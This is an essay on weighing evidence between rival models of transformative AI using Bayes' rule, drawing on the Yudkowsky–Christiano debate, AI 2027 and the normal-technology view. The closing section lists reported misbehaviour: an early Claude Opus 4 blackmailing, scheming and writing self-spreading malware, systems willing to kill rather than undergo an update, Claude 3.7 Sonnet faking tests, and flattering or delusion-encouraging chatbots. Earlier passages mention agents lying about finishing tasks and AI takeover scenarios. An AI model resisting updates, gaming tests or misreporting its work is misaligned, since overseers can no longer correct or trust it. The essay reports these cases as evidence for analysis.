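# How to weigh evidence between competing models of transformative AI

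## The rival models and the rule for changing one's mind

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, how fast the change will happen and how much warning there will be. It will arrive only once, if at all, so nobody can settle these disagreements by counting past cases, but people can compare models. A model of transformative AI is a set of claims about how such AI arrives and behaves, definite enough to imply probabilities for things that people can observe along the way. Each observation then favours some models over others, by an amount that Bayes' rule determines.

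Writers make the definition of transformative AI more precise in different ways. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), means systems that could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI timelines, uses economic growth instead. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes her definition, which is software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. With growth at a few per cent a year, that means roughly 30%. The same essay treats gross domestic product as an overrated measure of AI. This matters because some researchers expect the economy to change little until the most powerful systems already exist.

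### Four models

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a fast and local jump, in which one project builds a system that crosses some threshold of generality and pulls away from everyone else's. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this at length in an online exchange. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, world output grows at about 5% a year right up to the end. No period of spectacular growth comes first, because the system that could cause it also ends human control (he expects it to kill everyone). He compares the threshold to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each splitting atom sets off 0.999 further splits on average, but grows by itself at 1.001. He thinks self-improvement in AI works the same way, with a tiny difference in design producing an enormous difference in output.

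Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, expects change to be rapid but continuous, and to show in the economy beforehand. He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. This is usually called "slow takeoff", where takeoff means the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. It is slow only by comparison, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. In his model, AI speeds up AI research. At some point AI systems double the productivity of the whole field, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. By then, Christiano argues, the industry will have invested trillions of dollars, so no obscure prototype can suddenly overtake it. He expects any system that can transform itself in a day to have been preceded,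 years earlier, by one that could do so in a month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They too expect continuous progress, but with a sharp acceleration once AI systems fully automate AI research, and superintelligence soon afterwards. Later that year, these three and their best-known critics published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It gives the three forecasters' median dates for "strong AGI", systems that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply: 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. When the scenario came out, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively.

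The critics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, who hold that AI will spread slowly, over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides on their essay of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building a product on it, and both from diffusion, in which individuals first try the product and the wider world later adapts to it. Adapting can require retraining workers and changing laws, which a more capable system does not do by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that almost a year after "thinking" systems appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In the Asterisk statement, they expect that for at least fifty years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI.

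### Which parts fit together

A person can hold several of these claims at once. Kokotajlo and his co-authors combine Christiano's continuous progress with Yudkowsky's superintelligence. Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that bureaucracy slows adoption. He says that designing a vaccine takes a day but getting permission to sell it takes years, and he doubts that regulators would let ordinary AI transform housing or medicine. But he thinks adoption will stay slow only until some system is powerful enough to bypass the institutions altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits lie outside the system, so no improvement in its technical design can remove them. Slow adoption of AI is therefore poor evidence for either view over the other.

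The word "continuous" doesn't divide the models as neatly as it seems to. Yudkowsky grants that some precursor will always exist, if only an hour earlier, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have 10% of the effect. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which the AI-driven part grows faster than the rest but has no major effect on the total until just before it takes over, so gradual technological progress produces a sudden jump in GDP.

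The models conflict over timing and cause. Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one, while Yudkowsky expects it to stay on its usual path until a takeover, so they cannot both be right. Christiano's model is also hard to reconcile with the shorter timelines in the *AI 2027* camp. Its members thought in 2025 that the world would probably still look basically the same in early 2029. If strong AGI followed in 2030, and one-year doublings soon after that, there would not be enough time for a four-year doubling first.

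Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. But their framework might still be useful if strong AGI arrives gradually. They also warn against seeking a compromise between their view and *AI 2027*, because a mix of two causal accounts may contradict itself, and they say that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong. They disagree with the other models about the coming decades, not about what AI could eventually become.

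### Why the evidence is thin

Textbook exercises on updating beliefs use coins and patients. Everyone can picture a world in which the coin is bent or the patient is ill because, as *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* points out, that world is almost exactly like ours. A coin can also be flipped thousands of times. Transformative AI offers no such run of cases, so researchers turn to precedents, which they disagree about.

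Yudkowsky notes that the biological step from chimpanzees to humans was small, yet only humans build nuclear plants and spaceships. He infers that a modest change in design can unlock a very wide range of abilities. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage, so he expects usefulness to rise more evenly. They differ in the same way over AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Yudkowsky counts it as a broken trend, while Christiano sees it as what happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers. Christiano judged that any predictions for 2015 to 2020 based on Yudkowsky's views would have been "much more wrong than right". Yudkowsky, comparing his views with those of the economist Robin Hanson, thought those years had gone further his way than he had expected.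 Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts Yudkowsky and Hanson's 2008 debate over gradual change.

Economic history provides no firmer evidence. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doublings stop getting shorter after 1975. Karnofsky reports a projection of the long acceleration that reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He suggests that the more recent steadiness could be a blip, but cautions against relying on the projection. In earlier work for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. One candidate is the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, but the records from that time are too sparse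 for confidence.

Current developments are of limited help in choosing between the models, because their near-term predictions overlap so much. At a workshop in July 2025, participants including Larsen and Kapoor spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Yudkowsky and Christiano had run into the same problem four years earlier. Christiano thought he had found their real disagreement, but said it did not seem to lead to many different predictions in advance. Some observations can still help distinguish two models, but someone has to work out beforehand where the models' predictions differ.

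### Bayes' rule in odds form

Call the probability that a person gives to a claim her credence in it. Her prior is her credence before she takes an observation into account, and her posterior is her credence afterwards. For a model M1, a rival M2 and an observation E, the rule is:

P(M1 | E) / P(M2 | E) = [P(M1) / P(M2)] × [P(E | M1) / P(E | M2)]

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The vertical bar means "given". The likelihood of E under a model is the probability of E if the model is true, and the likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one model divided by the likelihood under its rival. The formula follows from the ordinary version of Bayes' rule, P(M1 | E) = P(M1) × P(E | M1) / P(E). When this equation is divided by the same equation for M2, P(E) cancels.

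In the 2021 exchange, Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky found that hard to imagine, but said that if AI had clearly caused such growth, he would accept it as the beginning of Christiano's story. Suppose a reader puts the odds of Christiano's model against Yudkowsky's at 1:3. She gives such a year, by some agreed date, a probability of 0.6 if Christiano is right and 0.3 if Yudkowsky is. These numbers are illustrative, and neither man offered them. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so if such a year occurs by that date, her odds move from 1:3 to 2:3. If she considers only these two models, her credence in Christiano's rises from 25% to 40%, and she still thinks Yudkowsky's is more likely.

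Someone who began at 3:1 in Christiano's favour would move to 6:1. The two readers still disagree about the odds, but they can agree that the year of growth doubled them without settling where their priors came from.

The odds between two models do not determine how much credence either deserves overall. Suppose the reader also takes a third model seriously, with priors of 0.1 for Christiano's model, 0.3 for Yudkowsky's and 0.6 for the third, and suppose the third model assigned the observation a probability of 0.9. Her posteriors are then about 0.09, 0.13 and 0.78. Christiano's model has doubled its odds against Yudkowsky's, but its probability has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.09.

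Counting evidence in bits is convenient because it replaces multiplication with addition. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so an observation that doubles the odds is worth one bit, a ratio of 8 is worth three, and a ratio of 1 is worth nothing. Odds go on the same scale. Odds of 1:3 are −1.58 bits, and adding one bit gives −0.58, or 2:3. This scale makes large claims easier to assess. For example, bringing a model from 1:1,000 to even odds takes about ten bits, or ten doublings. Bits from separate observations add up only if the observations are independent under each model. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* emphasizes this condition because people easily count one surprise several times.

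### Conservation of expected evidence

Bayes' rule also limits what a person may consistently say before the observation comes in. If seeing E would raise her credence in a model, then not seeing E must lower it, and the rise and the fall balance once she weights each by its probability. The proof takes two lines. The law of total probability splits the prior in two, and subtracting P(M) from both sides gives the balance:

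P(M) = P(E) × P(M | E) + P(not E) × P(M | not E)

0 = P(E) × [P(M | E) − P(M)] + P(not E) × [P(M | not E) − P(M)]

If one bracket is positive, the other must be negative. In the two-model example, the year of 10% growth has an overall probability of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.375. If it comes, credence in Christiano's model rises by 15 points, to 40%. If the date passes without it, credence falls by 9 points, to 16%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel, because 0.375 × 15 equals 0.625 × 9.

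The two moves need not be the same size. If an observation with a 5% chance would raise a model's probability by 20 points, its absence should lower that probability by only about one point. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing release such as GPT-5 nor a breakthrough announcement tomorrow should change anyone's view of their thesis, since it concerns how AI spreads and not how able it is. That is consistent, because they treat neither result as evidence. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI systems design better AI systems. Each year without it must therefore count in their favour, but only slightly if nearly everyone expected the year to pass without it.

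Christiano made a similar objection to Yudkowsky. He expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, to grow smoothly, and he complained that someone whose view is "who knows, could be anything" ought to be surprised each time the boring thing happens. Yudkowsky answered that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years should surprise him much. But if a leap would have been evidence for his model over Christiano's, the absence of a leap has to be evidence against it, even though his model allowed for both.

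### Striking observations that leave the odds alone

The likelihood ratio alone determines how much an observation should change the odds between two models. People's surprise depends on how improbable they thought the observation was, so it is often a poor guide to how much the odds should change.

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, are the clearest case. In the Asterisk statement, both camps expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would do so on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. That would be remarkable compared with the systems of 2020. But if the *AI 2027* model and the normal-technology model each gave it a probability of 0.7, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the observation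 would provide zero bits of evidence. A reader who started at odds of 1:3 would stay there. The same would be true if both models gave it a probability of 0.01, even though the result would be far more surprising. An unsurprising event with a probability of 0.9 under one model and 0.45 under the other would double the odds in favor of the first model.

Real cases are rarely so evenly balanced. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor stand-ins for real jobs, so a superhuman score on programming problems need not mean that a system can replace a programmer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap but considers it smaller, and treats RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Top marks on RE-Bench would leave the odds between the two camps roughly unchanged. The pace of research inside AI companies in the following years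 would shift those odds much more. Top marks would also count against the prediction that machine learning was about to stall, making both camps' views more likely relative to it.

None of the people behind the joint statement would have been very surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, so this failure would be no more useful than a perfect exam score for choosing between their models.

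## What a model must say before evidence can bear on it

The likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3 in the example of a year of 10% growth were made up. For a real observation, someone has to work out what the world would look like if the model were true, then judge how probable the observation would be in that world. If nobody can do this, Bayes' rule can't be applied, and even a spectacular event can't count for or against the model.

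According to *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, the first requirement for updating is that a person can "mentally inhabit" a hypothesis, even one she thinks very unlikely. She assumes it is true, works out its consequences, and asks how her beliefs would then change if she saw one thing or another. She also needs a definite hypothesis to begin with. A detective who can't think of any way the murder could have happened can't judge how likely a clue would be if a particular suspect were guilty, which is why the plots of murder mysteries often depend on finding the weapon or the time of death.

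### Reasoning inside a model one rejects

The essay suggests that this is harder than passing an Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to state an opposing view so well that its supporters take her for one of them. She might pass by repeating familiar arguments, but those won't give her a probability for something that has just happened. According to the essay, even the people who proposed the main models of AI often can't give such a probability.

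Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, shows what can go wrong when two sides have different ideas of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander answered that evolution never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply by rejecting this biological idea of human ability. They think people owe their abilities to learning and tools, including AI.

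The misunderstanding affects the likelihoods. Suppose an AI system beats unaided experts at predicting elections. On Alexander's reading, this result would be very improbable if Narayanan and Kapoor were right. On their own reading, the relevant comparison is with a trained team using good software, so the result is much weaker evidence against them. They write that they read his response several times and still couldn't tell where they disagreed with him.

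Outsiders can reconstruct a view more accurately with help from its proponents. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed a draft of *Lab vs. Life*, an outsider's reconstruction of their normal-technology view, and pointed out several errors. The essay reduces their view to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in charge even when it is tempting not to. If companies started handing whole businesses over to unsupervised systems, people would have chosen differently, but the prediction could still be right.

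A reader who has not had her understanding checked can still update, but by less. Say she gives an observation a probability of 0.6 under her own model and 0.1 under the rival. If it occurs, the odds move against the rival by a factor of six. Now suppose she admits an even chance that she has misread the rival, and that a competent supporter would have said 0.5. Her likelihood under the rival becomes the average, 0.3, and the factor falls to two. (These numbers are illustrative.)

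### What vagueness costs

A model can also be easy to understand and still imply very little. If an observation has ten possible outcomes, a vague model might give each a probability of 0.1. A definite model might give 0.7 to one outcome and split the other 0.3 evenly among the remaining nine, about 0.033 each. If the outcome given 0.7 occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 in favour of the definite model, or 2.81 bits. If any other outcome occurs, the ratio is one third, or 1.58 bits against the definite model.

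Greater confidence increases a model's possible loss much more than its possible gain. A model that gave 0.99 to one outcome would gain a factor of 9.9 if it was right and lose a factor of 90 if it was wrong. No model can gain more than a factor of ten against the vague one, because no probability exceeds 1. But there is no limit to what it can lose, and a model that gives zero probability to what happens is ruled out.

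If the definite model is true, it gains an average of 0.7 × 2.81 − 0.3 × 1.58, or about 1.5 bits, per observation. Seven independent observations of this kind would add about ten bits, multiplying its odds against the vague model by about a thousand. Hardly anyone should believe the vague model by then, even though no single result would have refuted it, since it allowed for every result.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is partly vague in this sense. They call their thesis "almost tautological" for readers who share their picture of how technology spreads. The *AI 2027* forecasters have pressed them to describe 2035 or 2045, and consider it a deficiency that they don't. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such scenarios are meaningful only within the forecasters' worldview, and that human choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. That is a fair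 reason not to write a scenario, but someone who allows for all those futures can't claim much credit when one of them happens.

Narayanan does commit to a timescale in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He claims that the last stage of adopting AI, in which organisations restructure their work around it, takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering. He cites electricity as a precedent. Factory owners gained little when they first swapped their steam engines for electric generators, and it took 40 years to develop factories laid out around the assembly line. He would clearly be wrong if AI restructured most industries in five years.

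### Christiano's complaint about unstated predictions

In 2023 Christiano argued about vagueness with a researcher who expected a fast takeoff. The researcher didn't regard large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as early versions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so he thought his view implied nothing about how much money they would make. He objected when Christiano treated the lack of a prediction as a forecast spread evenly across every order of magnitude from $10 million to $10 trillion. He pointed out that the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and nobody considers that a flaw in the law or claims that it predicts every half-life equally.

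Christiano agreed that a theory about AGI alone might imply nothing about the impact of earlier systems. But he argued that a claim about takeoff speed does have implications for it, because a fast takeoff means that earlier systems don't transform the world first. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore think pre-AGI systems are unlikely to have a very large impact, and should be able to say which levels of impact are unlikely. If all the improbability lies between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, for example, the whole update would come as AI passed through that range. Unless people who hold the view specify this, others can't tell which way to update as revenue grows. Christiano said he would keep updating anyway, using his own best guess at what the view implies. Critics who call the case for AI catastrophe unfalsifiable are making a harsher version of the same complaint.

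An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the missing prediction matters. Ana and Ben both expect a fast takeoff, and both give a 10% chance that pre-AGI systems will pass $10 trillion of impact. Ana expects growth to stop late, so she gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to passing $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Ben has no idea where it will stop and gives 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose the slow-takeoff model makes all three practically certain. When impact passes $1 trillion, Ana's odds of fast versus slow takeoff have fallen by only a fifth, while Ben's have fallen by more than half. At $10 trillion, both have fallen by a factor of ten. Most of Ana's fall comes in the last step, so at $1 trillion she could truthfully say that the evidence had hardly changed her view.

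The researcher's reply therefore works for a theory that really is independent of the path. His own definition of a fast takeoff came close to this. It required less than two years between widespread knowledge of how AGI algorithms can work and the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human control and understanding. Under that definition, language models could earn any amount beforehand. But Christiano said he would care much less about the researcher's concept of AGI if language models transformed the world before AGI. The researcher accepted this and made the prediction Christiano wanted, saying he expected AI not to be transformative until it was importantly different from today's language models.

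The researcher also had a good point about early revenue. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, so he thought everyone should have expected ordinary AI to earn at least $1 billion, whatever they believed about takeoff. Christiano disagreed, because he hadn't found it obvious that deep learning would handle customer support or write useful code. He thought such early success was almost certain if scaled-up deep learning was going to transform the world, and at most about 25% likely if AI was going to level off, so the evidence favored transformation by a factor of about four or more. He had raised his own probability of transformation from 25% to 50%, which triples the odds. The researcher thought early success was close to certain even if AI was going to level off, so their long argument about takeoff had narrowed to that one probability.

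### What the two camps jointly predict

The *AI 2027* forecasters and their critics did something similar in their joint statement. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had been at the July 2025 workshop with Larsen and Kapoor, wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views. The statement in Asterisk has eleven points. Six concern safety and policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend.
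- AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Developers should accept transparency rules and independent audits.
- Governments need their own expertise in AI.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI out of public view, would be dangerous.

People can agree on all of these while holding opposite models, so they are no help in choosing between the models. The other five points are forecasts:

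- Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology. When AI automates one part of AI research, other parts will hold the work back, so overall progress will accelerate, "but not dramatically so".
- Strong AGI, if someone develops and deploys it in the next decade, will not be a normal technology.
- AI systems will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
- Systems may still fail at simple errands in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived by then.
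- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

The forecast about strong AGI is also the test that Narayanan and Kapoor accept for their own view. The *AI 2027* forecasters think it more likely than not that companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within the decade. Suppose their model gives strong AGI by the end of 2035 a probability of 0.6, and the normal-technology model gives it 0.05. Neither camp offered these numbers. If strong AGI arrives by then, the odds move by a factor of 12 towards *AI 2027*. If it doesn't, they move by a factor of only 2.4 the other way. The normal-technology view could lose more from this test because its supporters have almost ruled out one of the two results.

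It could still be hard to tell whether the test has been met. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that people may not know whether someone has built AGI even afterwards, partly because the concept is so imprecise. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan treated self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as separate kinds of progress, none of which implies the others. He thinks a company could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory without putting people out of work, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would not satisfy him. The word "deployed" does make the test easier to apply, because systems that did nearly all human work more cheaply would soon show up in employment figures.

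High benchmark scores and failed flight bookings can't separate the models, because both predict them. Both even expect the same kind of booking failure, one no travel agent would make, such as getting lost in a website and then lying about having finished. But people can agree that something probably won't happen and still give it very different probabilities. The *AI 2027* forecasters agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. If their model gives it a 30% chance and the normal-technology model gives it 2%, again as an illustration, then its absence at the start of 2029 is weak evidence for normal technology, shifting the odds that way by a factor of 0.98 / 0.7 = 1.4.

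### Observations from 2026

Four measurements from 2026 bear on the dispute. METR, an independent organisation that studies AI capabilities and risks, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude systems. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the findings. In September Narayanan commented on Anthropic's figures for how much of its AI research it had automated. His keynote covered the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In May Narayanan and Kapoor recounted the writer Derek Thompson's argument that growth and employment looked as they would with any general-purpose technology.

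The likelihoods in the table are illustrative, and neither camp offered them.

| Observation | Value in 2026 | Likelihood under *AI 2027* / normal technology (illustrative) | Direction of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability progress at Anthropic, compared with before October 2025 | about 1.9 times as fast | 0.5 / 0.3 | towards *AI 2027*, by a factor of 1.7 |
| Anthropic's AI research at automation level 5, the level of full autonomy | 0% | 0.9 / 0.98 | barely towards normal technology |
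| Economic growth and unemployment | average growth, unemployment below 5% | 0.95 / 0.98 | almost none |
| Reliability of AI agents | up 5 to 10 percentage points in about two years, while accuracy rose steeply | 0.4 / 0.6 | towards normal technology, by a factor of 1.5 |

The economic figures barely change the odds because the *AI 2027* camp also expects a normal economy until strong AGI is close. Reliability is more informative. Narayanan's team measured, among other things, whether an agent with 70% accuracy succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time or fails unpredictably on any of them. A business can use the first kind of agent for the tasks it handles well, but it can't depend on the second for anything. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* forecasters say engineers will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take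 much longer. Reliability has improved slowly over two years, which fits the longer estimate somewhat better.

METR's result is the hardest to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' systems are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

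Both camps had predicted that research would accelerate, but not dramatically, and they never put a number on "dramatically". If doubling the pace counts as dramatic, METR's estimate contradicts a prediction they had all signed. Otherwise, it is what they expected. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had been more specific, expecting a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well outside that range, so he has a specific forecast to revise. The same essay puts the acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

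The result counts somewhat against Narayanan, who warned in September that automating tasks is not the same as speeding up progress. If METR is right, automating tasks has sped up progress at Anthropic. But another of METR's findings fits his view rather well. Employees using the most capable internal system reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while capabilities improved less than twice as fast as before. Such self-reports are unreliable, but if they are even roughly right, something other than individual output is limiting progress. Narayanan expects this because he thinks people will still have to do the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. However, METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks significant enough to prevent further progress.

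Both camps also agreed that AI systems would not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029, but this forecast may prove wrong sooner than either expected. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, while working with Claude. Nobody has verified the proof. Even if it is correct, the camps would have to decide whether a discovery made with a mathematician counts as independent, because their statement doesn't define the term. An undisputed case before 2029 would favour the *AI 2027* model if its supporters had thought one less unlikely than the other camp did, as they had with strong AGI.

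80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* says Cotra expects AI to outperform the best experts by the early 2030s at any task a person can do remotely from a computer. It argues that people should have leading indicators to warn them before explosive growth begins. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which currently runs benchmarks for AI agents, into an early warning system. It would identify when agents cross the capability thresholds that they consider necessary, but not always sufficient, for transformative effects in particular fields. If agents crossed the threshold in law, for example, and legal work looked much the same five years later, that would favour the normal-technology view, but it would be strong evidence against that view if law firms had replaced most of their lawyers within a year.

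## How background assumptions decide what an observation supports

A forecaster who expects capable AI agents to replace most lawyers within a year also assumes that courts will accept the agents' work and that the capability thresholds used to judge them measure what clients pay for. If agents crossed those thresholds and law firms kept their lawyers, the forecaster could give up one of these assumptions and keep their model of AI.

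A model needs claims like these, called auxiliary assumptions, before it predicts anything observable. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself, only as part of a group. When a prediction fails, they learn that at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but not which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further, claiming that a person can hold on to any statement if she changes enough of her other beliefs. The difficulty of testing a hypothesis by itself is now known as the Duhem–Quine problem.

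In the nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of every large planet. He calculated where another one had to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune about one degree from that spot. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from Newton's prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy. Le Verrier had reasoned the same way both times, and he couldn't have known from the failed predictions alone that the first was due to an unknown planet and the second to an error in Newton's theory.

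### Putting the assumption into Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule doesn't remove the problem, but it shows how much depends on the auxiliary assumption. For a hypothesis H, an auxiliary A and an observation E, the likelihood is an average over the two possibilities for A:

P(E | H) = P(E | H, A) × P(A | H) + P(E | H, not-A) × P(not-A | H)

Let H be the claim that advanced AI will be very hard to align, which is part of Yudkowsky's model. Let E be the observation that today's systems mostly behave well, and A the assumption that behaviour today reveals lasting motives. If H and A are both true, bad motives should already be visible, so the probability of E is 0.1. If H is true and A is false, companies that train their systems to be pleasant will get pleasant behaviour whatever the systems' motives, so the probability of E is 0.9. Under the rival hypothesis, that ordinary effort will be enough to align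 advanced AI, it is 0.95. These numbers are illustrative, as are those for the two readers below, who both start with even odds between H and the rival.

| Reader | P(A \| H) before | P(E \| H) | Move towards the rival | Credence in H afterwards | P(A \| H) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.3 | 0.66 | factor of 1.4 | 41% | 0.05 |
| Dan | 0.9 | 0.18 | factor of 5.3 | 16% | 0.5 |

Carla and Dan have seen the same thing and agree on every likelihood in the formula. They disagree only about A, but that makes E weak evidence for Carla and fairly strong evidence for Dan.

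The last column shows that E also counts against A if H is true. Supposing H, Dan now thinks it a toss-up whether behaviour reveals motives, where before he was nearly sure. He can't drop A after seeing E and claim that H had predicted good behaviour all along, because that would give H a likelihood of 0.9 instead of 0.18, overstating it by a factor of five. He can allow for not-A, but only at the 10% probability he gave it before seeing E.

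### The charge that the case for doom is unfalsifiable

This is roughly what critics accuse Yudkowsky of doing. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. That November the founders of Mechanize, a company working on automating jobs, replied to it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the movement has no canonical argument to answer, take the book as the nearest thing to one, and then argue in steps:

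1. The book's central claim is about present training methods. It holds that systems trained in this way will have preferences very unlike human ones, and will kill people as a side effect of pursuing them once they are powerful enough.
2. A claim about present methods should have consequences for present systems. Nobody needs to produce a hostile superintelligence, but a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".
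3. The book has almost no evidence of this kind. Its main chapter on the subject relies on a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an invented company.
4. The theory's most natural prediction fails. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, often giving it new tools, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.
5. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this away by calling language systems noisy evidence about their own motives. The same excuse would cover anyone's behaviour. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence of a plot nobody should take the second idea seriously.

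The critics add that the pair failed to foresee language models, and conclude that the theory only ever explains data after the fact.

Most of the disagreement is about assumption A, since step 4 needs it and step 5 objects to denying it. Step 4 also assumes that an existing AI system could gain something by plotting, which the critics don't mention. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a passage-by-passage reply, the forum user S.K. argues that a plot would gain such a system nothing, because no existing system could survive without people or take over from them. If that's right, even a system with terrible motives would probably not be plotting yet, so the absence of plots tells us little about its motives. The book itself predicts murder only after AI becomes strong enough to succeed.

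Step 2 is harder to dismiss, and even some people who take the danger seriously accept it. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees that the theory needs testable consequences for earlier systems. It expresses caution about assigning doom a high probability when the pessimists' arguments differ so much, but it doesn't conclude that the danger is small.

### Six behaviours and two rivals

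Yudkowsky and Soares do claim to have evidence from present systems. It is in the book's online supplement, on a page called *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They say that a system that deeply wants to help and a system with strange drives that usually coincide with helping would both be helpful in ordinary use. Only unusual cases can tell them apart, and they list six:

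- An early version of Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, tried to write self-spreading malware and left itself secret notes. Anthropic said that the released version behaved roughly like other systems.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten systems showed, "or at least acted out", a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests.
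- Grok, the system made by xAI, posted antisemitic abuse and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several systems encouraged users in delusions, some of which ended in psychosis or suicide.

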